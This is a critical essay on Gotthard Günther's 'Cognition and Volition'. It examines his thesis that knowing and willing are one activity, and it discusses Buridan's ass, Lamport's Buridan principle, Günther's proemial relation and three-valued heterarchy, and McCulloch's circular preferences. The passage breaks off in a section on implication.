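# Gotthard Günther's "Cognition and Volition" and the cybernetic theory of will

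## The essay and the old dispute over reason and will

In "Cognition and Volition," the German philosopher Gotthard Günther (1900–1984) argued that knowing and willing are one activity of a living system. In his view, philosophers had quarrelled for more than two thousand years over which governs the other because they took the two for separate things. He subtitled the essay a contribution to a cybernetic theory of subjectivity, his word for whatever thinks and decides.

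Günther came to the subject through his work on Hegel. The earliest of the main works listed in Castella's *Gotthard Günther* (2007) is a 1933 study of the theory of thinking in Hegel's *Logic*. Günther left Germany in 1937, following his wife, the Jewish psychologist Marie Günther-Hendel, and reached the United States in 1940 by way of Italy and South Africa. In September 1961, according to Müller's *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, he joined that laboratory at the University of Illinois on the recommendation of the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, and he stayed for about a decade. The physicist Heinz von Foerster had founded the laboratory in 1958. He had also edited the proceedings of the Macy conferences, where, according to the short biography *Who was Heinz von Foerster?*, cybernetics began.

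Cybernetics is the study of how machines, animals and societies steer themselves by using information about the effects of their actions. A thermostat is a simple example. It measures a room's temperature, switches the heating on or off, and then measures the result.

A heavily cut version of *Cognition and Volition* appeared with the papers from the American Society for Cybernetics' fall 1971 conference in Washington. The full text followed in 1979, in the second volume of Günther's collected papers, *Beiträge zur Grundlegung einer operationsfähigen Dialektik*. The short version came out in German in 1978, and three translators put the full text into German in 1985–86 for a Siemens-funded research project on distributed systems.

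Engineers had begun to give machines memory and a kind of decision-making, both of which European thinkers had long counted among the powers of the soul. In *Cognition and Volition*, Günther considers two ways to interpret this. Perhaps earlier thinkers had mistakenly attributed a few mechanical functions to the soul, and engineers were now correcting the mistake. Or perhaps the division between natural and supernatural was itself wrong. Günther favors the second interpretation, and his main evidence is the theologians' dispute over reason and will.

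### The dispute as Günther tells it

"Cognition and Volition" starts from the everyday distinction between events with impersonal physical causes, such as a rockfall, and events that look like the doings of a living thing that has motives and moves of its own accord. The living thing also seems to have two sides. It depends on its surroundings for what it knows, because it can only register what is there, including its own fantasies and errors. But it also has a will, which gives it some independence, since it can change its surroundings within limits and resist their pressure. Günther calls the first side cognition, in which the environment determines the system, and the second volition, in which the system determines something in its environment by deciding.

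Once people had distinguished reason from will, they asked which comes first. Günther finds both answers in the Bible. In Genesis, God creates the world by a decision for which nobody can give a reason. The Gospel of John begins with the Word, which Günther takes to mean reason. He also finds both answers in Plato. Socrates teaches that wrongdoing is only a mistake in knowledge, which puts reason first, while the *Republic* and the *Philebus* place the Idea of the Good above everything, including reason.

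The dispute then became acute three times. Greek science mostly held that reason could resolve the universe completely into objective terms. Christians answered that God had willed the world out of nothing, and they placed reason, the Logos, second, as the Son. In the high Middle Ages, Thomas Aquinas held that knowledge of the good determines the will, and that even God's will serves God's wisdom. Duns Scotus replied that a will determined by the intellect cannot do otherwise and so is not a will. In his view, God could have made the universe with exactly the opposite properties. Others went further. Francis of Meyronnes asked whether God was bound by the laws of logic or had chosen them, and Ockham wondered whether God might have made virtue out of what we call sin.

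The last stage of the dispute is between Kant and Hegel. On Günther's reading, Kant gave primacy to the will because theoretical reason, by its nature, falls into illusions that no amount of care can remove. Hegel denied that reason has this flaw. He assigned the will to law, morality and the state, and placed above them a reason subject only to itself.

This history is very compressed, and Günther gives no references for it. Kant belongs on the will's side only if "reason" means theoretical reason, since he identified the free will with practical reason. The question also changes during the dispute, from whether God's decision or God's wisdom came first in creation to whether a person's judgement moves their will. The first is about the origin of the world and the second is about minds, so someone could answer them differently. Part of the stalemate may therefore come from people arguing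 about different things, a more ordinary explanation than Günther's.

Günther argues that the dispute never ended because all sides shared a false assumption. He advises looking for what the parties to an endless dispute agree on, rather than what divides them. In this case, they all agreed that reason and will are two distinct faculties, which one can identify separately and set against each other. Simon (2016), in *Gotthard Guenther's Claim for a Cybernetics of Volition*, also reads him as breaking with a strict separation of reason and will. But Simon attributes the separation to the Cartesian tradition, while in Günther's account it is far older than Descartes.

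The advice is sensible, but it is only a guide to where to look, because a shared assumption can be true and still leave a hard question unanswered.

### One activity, two viewpoints

Günther argues that reason and will are a single activity of the mind seen from two viewpoints. He also describes this in terms of a living system that keeps changing its attitude toward its environment. The activity appears as reason in one attitude and as will in the other.

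He supports the thesis with two short arguments. Thought requires a will to think, because something has to produce a mental image and keep it in place. The will, in turn, cannot act without a perception of something that could move it, because a will that willed only itself would have no object to set it going.

The claim about the will is more convincing, because a decision has to be about something, and the decider needs some notion of what that is. The claim about thought fits a long calculation, which stops when the effort stops, but it fits poorly with a tune that runs through one's head all afternoon or a worry that comes back each time one pushes it away. Günther could answer that by "will" he means any activity of the system, conscious or not. His claim would then cover these cases, but it would no longer be about the will of the old dispute, which was a power to choose, since people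 don't choose to have a tune stuck in their heads.

Even if both arguments succeed, they show only that reason and will depend on each other, not that they are identical. The heart and lungs can't work for long without each other, but they are still two organs. Aquinas accepted that reason and will are mutually dependent and still counted them as two powers. In the *Summa Theologiae*, the intellect moves the will by presenting something as good, and the will moves the intellect by setting it to work.

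Günther needs a stronger argument to show that cognition and volition are the same thing seen from two viewpoints. A curve is concave from one side and convex from the other, and these are clearly two views of one thing, because anyone who knows the shape from one side can work out how it looks from the other. Günther would make his case if he could derive an account of volition from an account of cognition in the same way, just by changing the viewpoint. He attempts this later in the essay, first with a pair of mirror-image diagrams and then with a new logical relation, so the opening arguments are better read as motivation than as proof.

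Günther's own wording also wavers. Further on he writes of a constant interplay between cognition and volition, and of two interacting programs, which implies two activities rather than one. At the end he compares subjectivity to the theme of Elgar's *Enigma Variations*, which the composer never states. In this comparison, I, Thou, cognition and volition are variations, and nobody can identify the theme directly. This makes the thesis harder to test. If the one activity appears only as reason or as will, it is not obvious how to distinguish a single activity with two aspects from two activities that always occur together.

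Hegel is also a problem for the claim that nobody had seen this before. Günther allows for an occasional "timid doubt" and says that one can extract the identity of reason and will from Plato's late work, but Hegel asserted that identity confidently. In a lecture remark that editors print with paragraph 4 of the *Philosophy of Right*, he made fun of the idea that a person keeps thinking in one pocket and willing in the other, and said that they are not two faculties. He even gave both of Günther's reasons, that we cannot will without intelligence and cannot think without being active. So one of the six parties to the dispute did not share the assumption meant to explain it. Günther can still say that Hegel lacked the tools to turn the insight into a theory, and he does say that such tools were missing throughout the classical period. In that case the essay's new contribution is its logic,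 since the thesis is largely inherited.

Günther immediately concludes that if the will is not a separate faculty, there can't be a separate theory of it. He thinks this is why science has no theory of decision-making. He adds that science has no theory of thinking either, only a theory of the results of thinking. He later develops this criticism of classical logic.

### I and Thou

Günther proposes that subjectivity is spread across the I and the Thou rather than contained within any individual. The Thou is another subject as the I encounters it, and a common environment mediates between the two. Earlier philosophers looked for reason and will inside a single mind.

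Günther starts from how my own mind and another person's appear to me. When I attend to myself, all the activity goes into the attending, and the self I attend to is a passive object of thought, which Günther calls a "soul thing". When I attend to someone else, I find a body, which is a thing among other things, but the other mind never appears to me as a thing. I encounter it only in events that I attribute to a will that isn't mine and that I can't access, so it appears to me as a source of decisions.

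Günther immediately calls this too primitive as it stands, because I know that I also decide and that the other person's decisions have thoughts behind them. He thinks the solution is that I and Thou form an exchange relation, a symmetrical relation whose two sides can swap places. Each of us is I from our own position and Thou from the other's. When you observe me, you see my mind only as will, and I belong to your environment, which overlaps with mine.

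From this he concludes that the division between me and you replicates the structure of a division inside each of us, between the source of concepts and the source of decisions. The brain, as he puts it, repeats within itself the relation between I and Thou. Much depends on this claim, and he does very little to support it. The exchange relation shows that two people can trade the roles of observer and observed, but it doesn't follow that either person has the same structure internally. One could accept his whole account of how selves and others appear and still think that knowing and deciding are related quite differently.

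Günther also uses the replica claim to justify leaving out the Thou. If one brain already contains the structure, studying one brain is enough, so for the rest of the essay he assumes a solitary subject, the only living thing in the cosmos. He admits that this discards one of the strongest hints that subjectivity is part of any environment. He still considers it progress over the classical scientific picture, in which the observer describes a lifeless universe because he has left out even himself.

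### The earlier version, from Schelling

Günther had already worked on the passage from thought to will in a manuscript of 213 handwritten pages that he never published. In the online edition (Günther 2026, in *Metaphysik der Institution*), the editors guess that he wrote it in the mid-1950s, but he quotes a book from 1957, so he was still working on it then or later.

The manuscript is about reflection, the process by which the mind forms images of objects in the world. Günther thinks there is no final answer to whether an image belongs with the mind that made it or with the object it shows, because the mind can always treat the image as an object and form a new image of it. One thinks about a thing, then about one's thought of the thing, then about that second thought, and the original thing disappears behind the layers of thought. He reads German idealism as working out this gradual loss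 of the thing. Kant left the thing in itself only a regulative role, as an idea that guides inquiry. For Fichte, the I never reaches anything except images of images. Hegel abolished the thing in itself altogether.

In his late philosophy, Friedrich Schelling saw what was wrong with this victory. Thought that has dissolved every object into concepts has still not produced itself. It began only because something was already there to resist it, and at its end it meets the fact of its own existence, which no concept made necessary. Drawing on books about Schelling by Helmut Schelsky and Walter Schulz, Günther writes that reflection passively mirrors only what is necessary. When it meets a contingent fact like this one, which might have been otherwise, it turns into will and acts beyond itself.

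This seems to support the one-activity thesis better than the arguments about mutual dependence do. If reflection itself becomes will, the two are a single process, named differently according to what it faces. The later essay keeps this pattern but drops the metaphysics. In it, a system registers what the world determines and decides what the world leaves open. Günther takes the turn from reflection to will over from Schelling, but the manuscript does not explain what drives it. Contingent fact might just as well leave thought baffled.

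Schelling ranked volitional reflection above contemplative reflection and concluded with God. Günther calls the ranking arbitrary, sets the religious conclusion aside, and treats the two as equal because, he says, both rest on an exchange between subject and object.

He also sketches a will that reflects on itself, an idea that does not appear in the essay. When the world changes so much that a person's old ways of thinking lose their objects, the will that took its motives from that thinking has to choose. It can hold on and play with fantasies, or it can reject its own direction and no longer want to want as it did before.

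In the manuscript, Günther follows Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* in holding that a self cannot form by contrast with things alone and needs another consciousness to distinguish itself from. On this view, a subject that is the only one in the cosmos is a contradiction. Günther introduces just such a subject in the essay as a temporary simplification. If the manuscript is right, this simplification omits more than detail, because the essay's lone knower and decider could never have become a self without other people.

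## How one system both knows and wills

Günther's solitary subject knows or wills depending on its relation to its surroundings. It knows when they act on it so strongly that it can only adapt, and it wills when they are neutral toward its needs and it has to produce an action of its own.

### Which side dominates

Günther attributes the difference to structural complexity. When the environment is structurally more complex than the system, the environment dominates and the system is in the cognitive state. When the environment is less complex, at least in the respects that concern the subject, the system dominates and is in the volitional state. In both states, the system and the environment stand in an order relation, meaning that one ranks above the other, but the ranking in one state is the reverse of the ranking in the other.

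He illustrates this with two diagrams. Each has a rectangle for the environment and, inside it, a square for the subject. A single-headed arrow shows which side acts on the other, and a double-headed arrow stands for an exchange relation between two alternatives. In figure 1, for cognition, the single-headed arrow runs from the rectangle into the square, and the double-headed arrow is inside the square. In figure 2, for volition, the single-headed arrow runs from the square out into the rectangle, where the double-headed arrow is.

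The double arrow stands for a pair of alternatives, and its place depends on whether the system is knowing or willing. When someone looks out of the window to see whether it is raining, the weather determines the answer, but the alternative between "it is raining" and "it is not" exists only in the person's thinking. Günther holds that thought needs such a pair so that it can move between affirming and denying. The pair also gives the thinker the freedom to be wrong, which a stone lacks. He therefore only half accepts Democritus's theory of perception, in which objects send tiny copies of themselves into a passive mind. He agrees that the world dominates in cognition, but not that the mind is passive. In volition, the alternative is out in the world, for example as two paths, and the system has to take one of them.

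Günther admits that the diagrams separate cognition and volition, which always occur together. Near the end of the essay, he adds that dominance comes in degrees. The environment dominates the subject less as more volition enters into cognition, and its dominance grows again when someone, like Hamlet, gets so caught up in images that they can't decide.

Günther gives no measure of structural complexity, and some ordinary cases don't fit his condition. A prisoner has to accept that his door is locked, though the door is much simpler than he is, and a trader still has to decide what to buy in a stock market far more complex than any trader. Counting only the complexity that concerns the subject may help with the trader, for whom the market comes down to a few options, but it makes the door harder to explain, because only one fact about it concerns the prisoner. Both cases depend on whether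 the surroundings determine what the system does, which is the neutrality Günther started with. Without an independent measure of complexity, calling the surroundings "less complex" may just be another way of saying that they leave the choice open.

### A criterion of life

Günther also uses neutrality to distinguish living from lifeless things. If nothing in the world pushes a lifeless thing one way or another, it may stay inactive. But he insists that a living system *must* respond to neutrality with an act of self-determination, because its inner organization forces it to. He writes in English that a neutral environment has no "positive influence" on the system. His German translators write "determining influence", which is clearer because a neutral environment can affect the system without determining what the system does.

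Günther argues that a living system must stay more complex than its surroundings. In cognition, the surroundings maintain the difference between system and world. When the surroundings are neutral, nothing outside the system maintains that difference, so the system must do so by producing events of its own.

The German philosopher Arnold Gehlen, under whom Günther had worked at Leipzig in the 1930s, had a similar idea about humans. Beller (2010) explains in *Anthropologie und Ethik bei Arnold Gehlen* that Gehlen thought humans lack the instincts that fit an animal to its surroundings, and so have to act and remake nature to survive. But Gehlen used this idea to distinguish humans from animals, while Günther applies the compulsion to act to everything alive.

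That is harder to defend, because the criterion seems to leave out some living things and include others that don't obviously will anything. A dormant seed is alive, but it can lie in dry soil for years without acting. Some bacteria fit the criterion better, since they keep swimming and changing direction at random even in a uniform liquid, but few people would say that they have a will.

### One causal chain

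Günther writes that volition is as causally determined as an avalanche, even when a living system produces its own actions, and that the whole world, including its subjects, is fully determined. Because living systems came out of the environment, there is a single causal chain rather than one starting in things and another in minds. This chain runs from the environment into the living system and back out again.

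Causation changes form as it passes through the subject. A system needs an image of the world to decide, so Günther calls the alleged freedom of the will "image-induced" causality. A rock rolls down a mountain because of the slope and its weight, while a hiker goes down because she has seen dark clouds and pictures herself on the summit in a storm. Her descent has causes too, but one of them is a picture of something that hasn't happened. From outside, this looks like a new force unrelated to ordinary causes, and Günther thinks the myth of an undetermined will came from this appearance. He calls the process a feedback loop through the subject and says its structure is much more complex than that of feedback in physical systems, but he doesn't explain what the extra complexity consists of.

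Günther credits Gehlen with two ideas. The first, which follows Leibniz, is that freedom is a "plus of determination," something the living system adds to the physical conditions, rather than a gap in physical causation. The second is that freedom concerns an event's structural form rather than its material side, so the event will happen anyway, but its form can change.

The first idea explains the hiker's case well, but the second is less clear. If the hiker goes down, her body ends up somewhere else, which is a material difference and not only a formal one. If the world is fully determined, the form of the event is determined too, so it can't be the part that was still open.

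Gehlen's own view of freedom was more demanding. In the 1933 foreword to his book on free will, reprinted in *Theorie der Willensfreiheit und frühe philosophische Schriften*, he writes that free will is only superficially arbitrary choice, and that in its highest form it is necessity, because a person freely gives up freedom. He also quotes with approval the philosopher Nicolai Hartmann, who argued that willing is possible only in a world where everything is subject to causation, since anyone who pursues an end relies on the means having their effects.

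In another early essay in that volume, Gehlen says that an action starts from an idea of the world as it is *not* but ought to be. Image-induced causality lacks such an idea, and a picture of how things are doesn't give a system any reason to change them. The hiker goes down because she also wants to stay dry and alive. Günther mentions needs, but he doesn't build a goal into the image, although a theory of will seems to require one.

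Günther's position is close to compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if every event has sufficient causes. Hobbes and Hume held versions of this view, in which people act freely when they act on their own desires and nothing stops them. Günther agrees that freedom cannot mean a lack of causes. But compatibilists also want to tell free acts from unfree ones, and image-induced causality only distinguishes actions from events like avalanches. A cashier who hands over money at gunpoint acts on a vivid image of the world, and so does an addict looking for a dose. The account also doesn't meet Duns Scotus's demand that a will be able to do otherwise. If the whole chain is determined, the hiker could have stayed on the summit only if something earlier had been different.

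### Buridan's ass

Günther's main example is a puzzle traditionally associated with John Buridan, a fourteenth-century rector of the University of Paris. An ass stands midway between two bundles of hay, and the two options are equal in every respect. If conditions determine every event, equal conditions cannot turn its head either way, and it must starve. But everyone expects the ass to eat. The traditional conclusion is that the ass has a freedom that conditions don't determine.

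Günther accepts that the ass will eat but rejects the conclusion. He thinks an act that comes from a mere lack of causes makes sense only if the soul is a visitor from a supernatural world, so he explains the act by its structure instead. The two bales form an exchange relation, since swapping them would change nothing. But a subject's relation to its world also needs order, and because the environment supplies none here, the ass has to. When it turns to one bale, it ranks that bale above the other, which becomes something it might have chosen but did not. Before the choice, the ass faces only an alternative, not yet an object. By choosing, it establishes what is objective for it and itself as a subject distinct from that object.

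Günther considers the objection that both bales are equally real whatever the ass does. He agrees, but replies that this is a judgement of contemplative reason, which belongs to figure 1, while the ass's choice belongs to figure 2. For the will, the bale the ass is not eating is only a possible meal. Judgements about what exists may motivate the will, but they don't control how it acts.

The reply works if "objective" means "what the ass is actually dealing with." Then the two statements don't conflict, because one is about which bales exist and the other is about which bale the ass eats. But Günther also describes the world of the will as a "nebulous field of potentialities" that only the will can turn into solid realities. The example doesn't support this, because the hay was already solid and the ass only turned a possible meal into an actual one.

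Another question is why the ass goes left rather than right. If the world is fully determined, something must settle this, and since the bales are equal, it must be something else, perhaps in the ass. Leibniz argued similarly in the *Theodicy* that a perfect balance could never occur, because a cut through the middle of the ass would not divide the universe into two matching halves. Some small difference, perhaps one the animal never notices, always makes it go one way. Günther needs something similar, so to "supply the missing order" may only mean that the ass was already leaning slightly to the left.

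### Breaking a tie without a will

A short computer program can break a tie as the ass does, by comparing two numbers and, if they are equal, taking the first or picking one at random. The program also turns a symmetrical alternative into an order, in which one option is chosen and the other remains only a possibility. The ability to break a tie therefore can't be what distinguishes a will.

Günther also requires that the system's own organization force the act. The program meets this requirement, because the rule is part of its organization and forces a choice every time. The rule can count as the program's own even though a programmer put it there, since the ass's habits also came from outside, through evolution and upbringing, and Günther holds that every living system comes out of its environment.

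Günther's better answer is that a living system acts to maintain itself. The ass will die if it doesn't eat, while a program that stops running loses nothing comparable. This difference is real, but it has little to do with ties, because the ass also keeps itself alive when there is only one bale and nothing to choose. If self-maintenance is what matters, Buridan's ass is the wrong example, and the theory needs to explain what it means for a system to have something at stake.

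### No guarantee of a decision in time

Günther also assumes that the ass *will* choose, because it cannot remain in suspended choice. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2012) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that nothing can guarantee a choice within a fixed time, because no system can always make a discrete decision within a bounded time if the input to that decision varies continuously.

One bale is at position 0 and the other at position 1, and the ass starts at some point $x$ between them. Let $A_t(x)$ be its position after time $t$. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so $A_t(0) = 0$ and $A_t(1) = 1$. Lamport assumes that the ass is a physical mechanism and that such mechanisms are continuous, so a small enough change in the starting point makes only a small change in where the ass is at time $t$. As $x$ moves from 0 to 1, $A_t(x)$ must therefore pass through the values in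 between. So for any $t$, even one long enough for the ass to starve, there is a range of starting points from which it has not reached either bale.

A rule that the ass goes left whenever it can't decide doesn't help, because the ass first has to decide whether it can't decide. A general preference for the left bale only moves the point of indecision closer to the right bale. Random disturbances don't help either, because they are as likely to push the ass into indecision as out of it. Lamport and Palais (2017), in *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, derive the same result for any device that makes a discrete decision from a continuous range of inputs, provided the device behaves continuously.

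Engineers ran into this problem in real computers. A computer has to check whether an outside device has signalled for attention, and the signal may be changing at that moment. If 0 volts means no and 5 volts means yes, a wire can end up at 2.5 volts, which some circuits read as yes and others as no. Lamport thinks some early systems probably failed once or twice a week because of this. Designers now give the circuit a little more time to settle, since the chance that it has not settled falls exponentially over time. The tie-breaking program avoids the problem only because it compares numbers that are already stored. Whatever measured the bales first had to turn a continuous quantity into those numbers.

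In a note on *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport recalls a psychology paper about how long people take to choose between two nearly equal options. The paper's formula gave an infinite time for exactly equal options, and the data fitted the formula perfectly, but the psychologist still drew a curve with a maximum time.

The result depends on continuity, which no experiment can establish. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* adds that continuity must be proved for each model, because some reasonable models that mix discrete and continuous variables allow a device that always decides in time. But Günther offers no reason to think that animals are such devices, so his "must act" should probably be weakened to "will almost always act soon." By Lamport's argument, the ass can get stuck even between unequal bales, if it starts on the boundary between the points that lead it left and those that lead it right.

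However, Lamport suggests that perception works in the same way, because seeing something as a chair or a dog means picking one of several categories on the basis of continuously varying light. Recognizing a dog at dusk would then already involve something like a decision, which would support Günther's claim that there is no cognition without some volition. But it would also conflict with the single arrow in figure 1, which suggests that the knower simply receives facts from the world.

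## The logic Günther proposed to join cognition and volition

Günther's two diagrams show a system that knows and a system that wills, but they don't show how one turns into the other. He thinks ordinary logic can't describe this change, so in the second half of the essay he sketches a logic that could.

### What ordinary logic leaves out

Günther first objects that logic describes the contents and results of thinking but leaves out the activity. A logician can show that "Socrates is mortal" follows from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man," but not how or why anyone gets from the premises to the conclusion. Günther compares people who mistake logic for a theory of thinking to someone who confuses the furniture in a new apartment with the movers who carried it in.

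Most logicians would accept this description but deny that it describes a fault. Gottlob Frege, who founded modern logic, insisted on separating the laws of truth from the psychology of how people form beliefs. Günther also understates how much work had been done on the process. Alan Turing had broken calculation down into mechanical steps in 1936, and by the 1950s there were programs that searched for proofs. Günther answers that computers are not aware of the difference between their operations and what those operations refer to. He may be right, but that objection is about meaning rather than process.

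He also objects to the symmetry of two-valued logic, the ordinary kind in which every statement is either true or false. Swapping true and false everywhere turns "and" into "or" but keeps the system's structure. This symmetry suits the movement of thought between affirming and denying. But Günther argues that two interchangeable values can't show whether the subject or the environment dominates.

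This is false as a claim about what logic can state, because "The environment dominates the subject, and the subject does not dominate the environment" is an ordinary two-valued statement. Günther's point must be that anyone who writes it is looking at both sides from outside, as if comparing the weights of two stones. The statement describes an asymmetry, but the truth values remain symmetrical. Even so, two-valued logic has an asymmetrical operation, "if … then," because a true statement implies only true ones while a false statement implies both true and false ones. Günther later uses implication to represent dominance.

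### Relator and relatum

Günther wants an operator that exchanges form and content, an exchange he says classical logic does not allow. He first distinguishes the parts of a relation. In "Anna is taller than Ben," Anna and Ben are the relata, the things related, and "is taller than" is the relator, which relates them. The relation is the relator and relata together. He then identifies the subject with the relator and the object with the relatum, because a subject has objects, while an object as such has none.

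If Anna and Ben trade places, $R(x, y)$ becomes $R(y, x)$, and the relator stays where it was. Günther is interested in a different exchange, in which a relator and a relatum take each other's roles. This can't happen within one relation, since "is taller than" can't change places with Ben. It can only happen across logical levels, which he numbers with subscripts. Suppose we have

$$R_{i+1}(x_i, y_i)$$

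If one of the relata becomes a relator, it relates things one level further down:

$$R_i(x_{i-1}, y_{i-1}), \quad \text{where } R_i = x_i \text{ or } y_i$$

If the relator becomes a relatum, a relator one level further up relates it to something else:

$$R_{i+2}(x_{i+1}, y_{i+1}), \quad \text{where } R_{i+1} = x_{i+1} \text{ or } y_{i+1}$$

Günther's example is an atom, which is a relator for the elementary particles that make it up but a relatum in a molecule. Similarly, a judge who ranks singers is a relator, but when a committee ranks the judges, she is a relatum.

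Günther calls this the proemial relation, from the Greek word for a prelude, because he thinks it comes before exchange and order and makes both possible. It is an exchange because the two sides trade roles, and it involves order because each trade moves up or down a level. He finds the relation already implicit in Hegel and correctly described in a 1904 book by the theologian Karl Heim.

Günther then applies this logic to cognition and volition. Someone who swaps snow skis for water skis in summer exchanges two things directly. The switch from knowing to willing involves four, because subject and object also trade places. While a person is thinking, the whole universe is content of that person's consciousness, but when the person acts, the act is part of the content of the universe. So neither cognition nor volition permanently ranks above the other. Günther contrasts this with Aristotle,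 for whom matter always ranks below form. Under that scheme, a philosopher had to put first whichever of reason and will he identified with form.

Günther's logic should let us turn an account of cognition into an account of volition by changing our viewpoint, as with the two sides of a curve. His rule is that the same formula belongs to a calculus of cognition if we read the relator as the subject, and to a calculus of volition if we read it as the object. But this rule only changes the labels, and nothing in the formula corresponds to deciding.

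Günther's formulas also conflict with his claim that the proemial relation is heterarchical, meaning that it has no fixed top or bottom and can run in a circle. The formulas describe a hierarchy of levels, as when particles make up atoms and atoms make up molecules. Even if the levels have no top, they don't form a circle, because no molecule is ever part of its own particles.

### Operators that act on operators

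Logicians and programmers already let operators act on other operators. For example, the operation "twice" performs any given operation two times. Applied to "double," it gives a new operation that turns 3 into 12. Here "double" is a relator with respect to the number 3 and a relatum with respect to "twice," which is one level up. This fits Günther's formulas exactly, and Bertrand Russell's theory of types had used such levels since 1908.

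Günther anticipates part of this objection. He replies that type theory, and languages for talking about other languages, can only treat a complete relation as a relatum, and never deal with how a relator is related to a relatum. This fairly describes "It is true that Anna is taller than Ben," which contains a complete relation. But "twice" takes the operator "double" without any number for it to act on.

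Kaehr and Mahler (1996), in *Introducing and Modelling Polycontextural Logic*, have a better reply. Rudolf Kaehr knew Günther and spent much of his career extending Günther's logic. Their example comes from the lambda calculus, a formal theory of functions that many programming languages draw on. The expression $(f\,x)(x\,f)$ uses both $f$ and $x$ as operator and as operand. But the calculus identifies symbols only by their form. It can't express whether the two occurrences of $f$ are a single object in a computer's memory or two copies, or whether the computer should evaluate the two halves together or one after the other. In Kaehr and Mahler's view, the proemial relation requires a single object to have both roles at the same time.

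Kaehr and Mahler built an operation that takes two operators, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and two operands, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and applies $R_1$ to $x_1$ and $R_2$ to $x_2$ in parallel. If $x_1$ and $R_2$ are the same object at the same memory address, that object is an operand in one computation and an operator in the other. They suggest using the operation for programs that inspect and change themselves while they run, since earlier systems of this kind had to alternate between running and inspecting. They also describe a closed form in which $R_1$ and $x_2$ are the same object too, so each of the two objects operates on the other, which gives the circle that Günther's formulas lack.

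The difference between one shared object and two copies matters only if something changes the object. Two people editing a shared document see each other's changes, which they wouldn't if each had a separate copy. Ordinary programming languages can handle this difference, and Kaehr and Mahler concede that their model is only an application and interpretation of a classical formalism. They think a proper treatment would need a different kind of formal language. For now, their program is evidence that ordinary computers can imitate at least part of the proemial relation, which makes it harder to argue that the relation lies beyond classical methods.

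### Three values and a circle

Günther demonstrates heterarchy with the familiar operations "and" and "or." If 1 stands for true and 2 for false, then when two statements differ, "and" gives the higher number, because one false part makes the whole false, and "or" gives the lower. Günther abbreviates "and" as K, for conjunction, and "or" as D, for disjunction. He then adds a third value, 3, and chooses K or D separately for each pair of values, always in the order 1-2, 2-3, 1-3. KKD therefore takes the higher of 1 and 2, the higher of 2 and 3, and the lower of 1 and 3. If both statements have the same value, the result is that value.

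There are eight such operations:

| Operation | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 3 | Order of preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KKK | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3, then 2, then 1 |
| KDK | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2, then 3, then 1 |
| DKK | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3, then 1, then 2 |
| KKD | 2 | 3 | 1 | circle |
| DDK | 1 | 2 | 3 | circle |
| KDD | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2, then 1, then 3 |
| DKD | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1, then 3, then 2 |
| DDD | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1, then 2, then 3 |

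Six of them rank the three values, one for each possible order. KKD instead forms a circle in which 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2, and 1 beats 3, as in rock, paper, scissors. DDK is the same circle in reverse.

In a circle, the result depends on how we group the values. Under KKD, combining 2 with 3 gives 3, and combining 1 with that gives 1. But combining 1 with 2 first gives 2, and combining that with 3 gives 3. A ranking never has this problem, because the result is the top value however we group them. Günther doesn't discuss the problem, which appears only with a third variable. He uses two, though he says the complete structure would need a third.

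He does show where the circles come from. In two-valued logic, one can turn "and" into "or" by negating both statements and then negating the result. With three values, negation means rearranging the values, for example by swapping 1 and 2. Günther gets the other five rankings from KKK in this way, but he can't get the circles, because renaming the items in a ranking only gives another ranking. To make a circle, he has to combine two rankings:

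$$p \text{ KKD } q = (p \text{ DKD } q) \text{ KKK } (p \text{ KDD } q)$$

DKD and KDD both give 1 for the pair (1, 3) but differ on the other two pairs. For those, KKK gives the higher number, which is 2 for (1, 2) and 3 for (2, 3).

This is Condorcet's paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If three voters rank the values as DKD, KDD and KKK do, a majority prefers 2 to 1, a majority prefers 3 to 2, and a majority prefers 1 to 3, although each voter's ranking is consistent. So a heterarchy doesn't need a new kind of logic, only several rankings and a rule for combining them. The paradox is still useful to Günther, because it means that a system can lack an overall ranking even when each of its parts has one.

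The tables are also ordinary three-valued logic, and a program can store KKD as nine numbers. In *A Class of n-Valued Statement Calculi* (1997), the logician Hannes Leitgeb counts 19,683 possible operations on two statements with three values. He cites an older theorem that two operations are enough to build all of them. One takes the higher value, and the other turns 1 into 2, 2 into 3 and 3 into 1.

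### McCulloch's circular preferences

Günther took the word "heterarchy" from Warren McCulloch, who had recommended him to the laboratory in Illinois. In his 1945 paper *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets*, McCulloch asked what kind of nervous system could produce circular preferences. He reasoned that when an animal can't do two things at once, the nerve circuit for one action has to inhibit the circuit for the other. If the animal ranks its possible actions, one can draw the whole network on a flat sheet without crossing lines. Six neurons are enough for an animal to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, but one can draw that network without crossing lines only on a surface like that of a doughnut.

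Arbib points out in *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values* that the dictionary meaning of "heterarchy" was rule by an alien. McCulloch's sense became common in cybernetics, where the word refers to structures that one might expect to be hierarchical but are not.

Circular preferences can't fit a single utility scale, which gives the preferred option in any pair the higher number. A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A, so A's number would have to be higher than itself. McCulloch thought one real case was enough to prove that values have no common scale, and he wrote that research on aesthetics, economics and conditioned reflexes had already found such cases.

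The proof works if the preferences are stable, but that is hard to establish. Someone choosing among three apartments might compare the first and second by rent, the second and third by size, and the first and third by location. The choices can then form a circle because the standard changes with each comparison. McCulloch also saw a higher kind of consistency in circular preferences. His network shows that a nervous system could produce them reliably, but not that they are sensible.

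His A, B and C are things that an animal might do. Günther's 1, 2 and 3 stand for cognition, volition and exchange, and he writes that it doesn't matter which number stands for which. If 1 is cognition, 2 is volition and 3 is exchange, KKD puts volition ahead of cognition, exchange ahead of volition, and cognition ahead of exchange. Swapping the numbers for cognition and volition puts cognition ahead of volition instead. Günther doesn't explain what it would mean for exchange, which is a relation, to come ahead of either.

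But he needs a third item, because two things can't form a circle of this kind. Reason and will alone can only take turns leading, or each lead in a different respect. Aquinas could have accepted that much, since he already held that each moves the other. Günther's demonstration therefore shows that three-valued logic allows circles, but not that the relation between cognition and volition is heterarchical.

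### Degrees of dominance

Günther uses implication to represent the dominance of subject over environment, or the reverse, because implication isn't symmetrical. In his three-valued version, "$p$ implies $q$" has the value 1 if $p$ and $q$ have the same value or if $p$'s value is the higher number. Otherwise it takes its value from one of the eight operations, so each row of the table also defines an implication.

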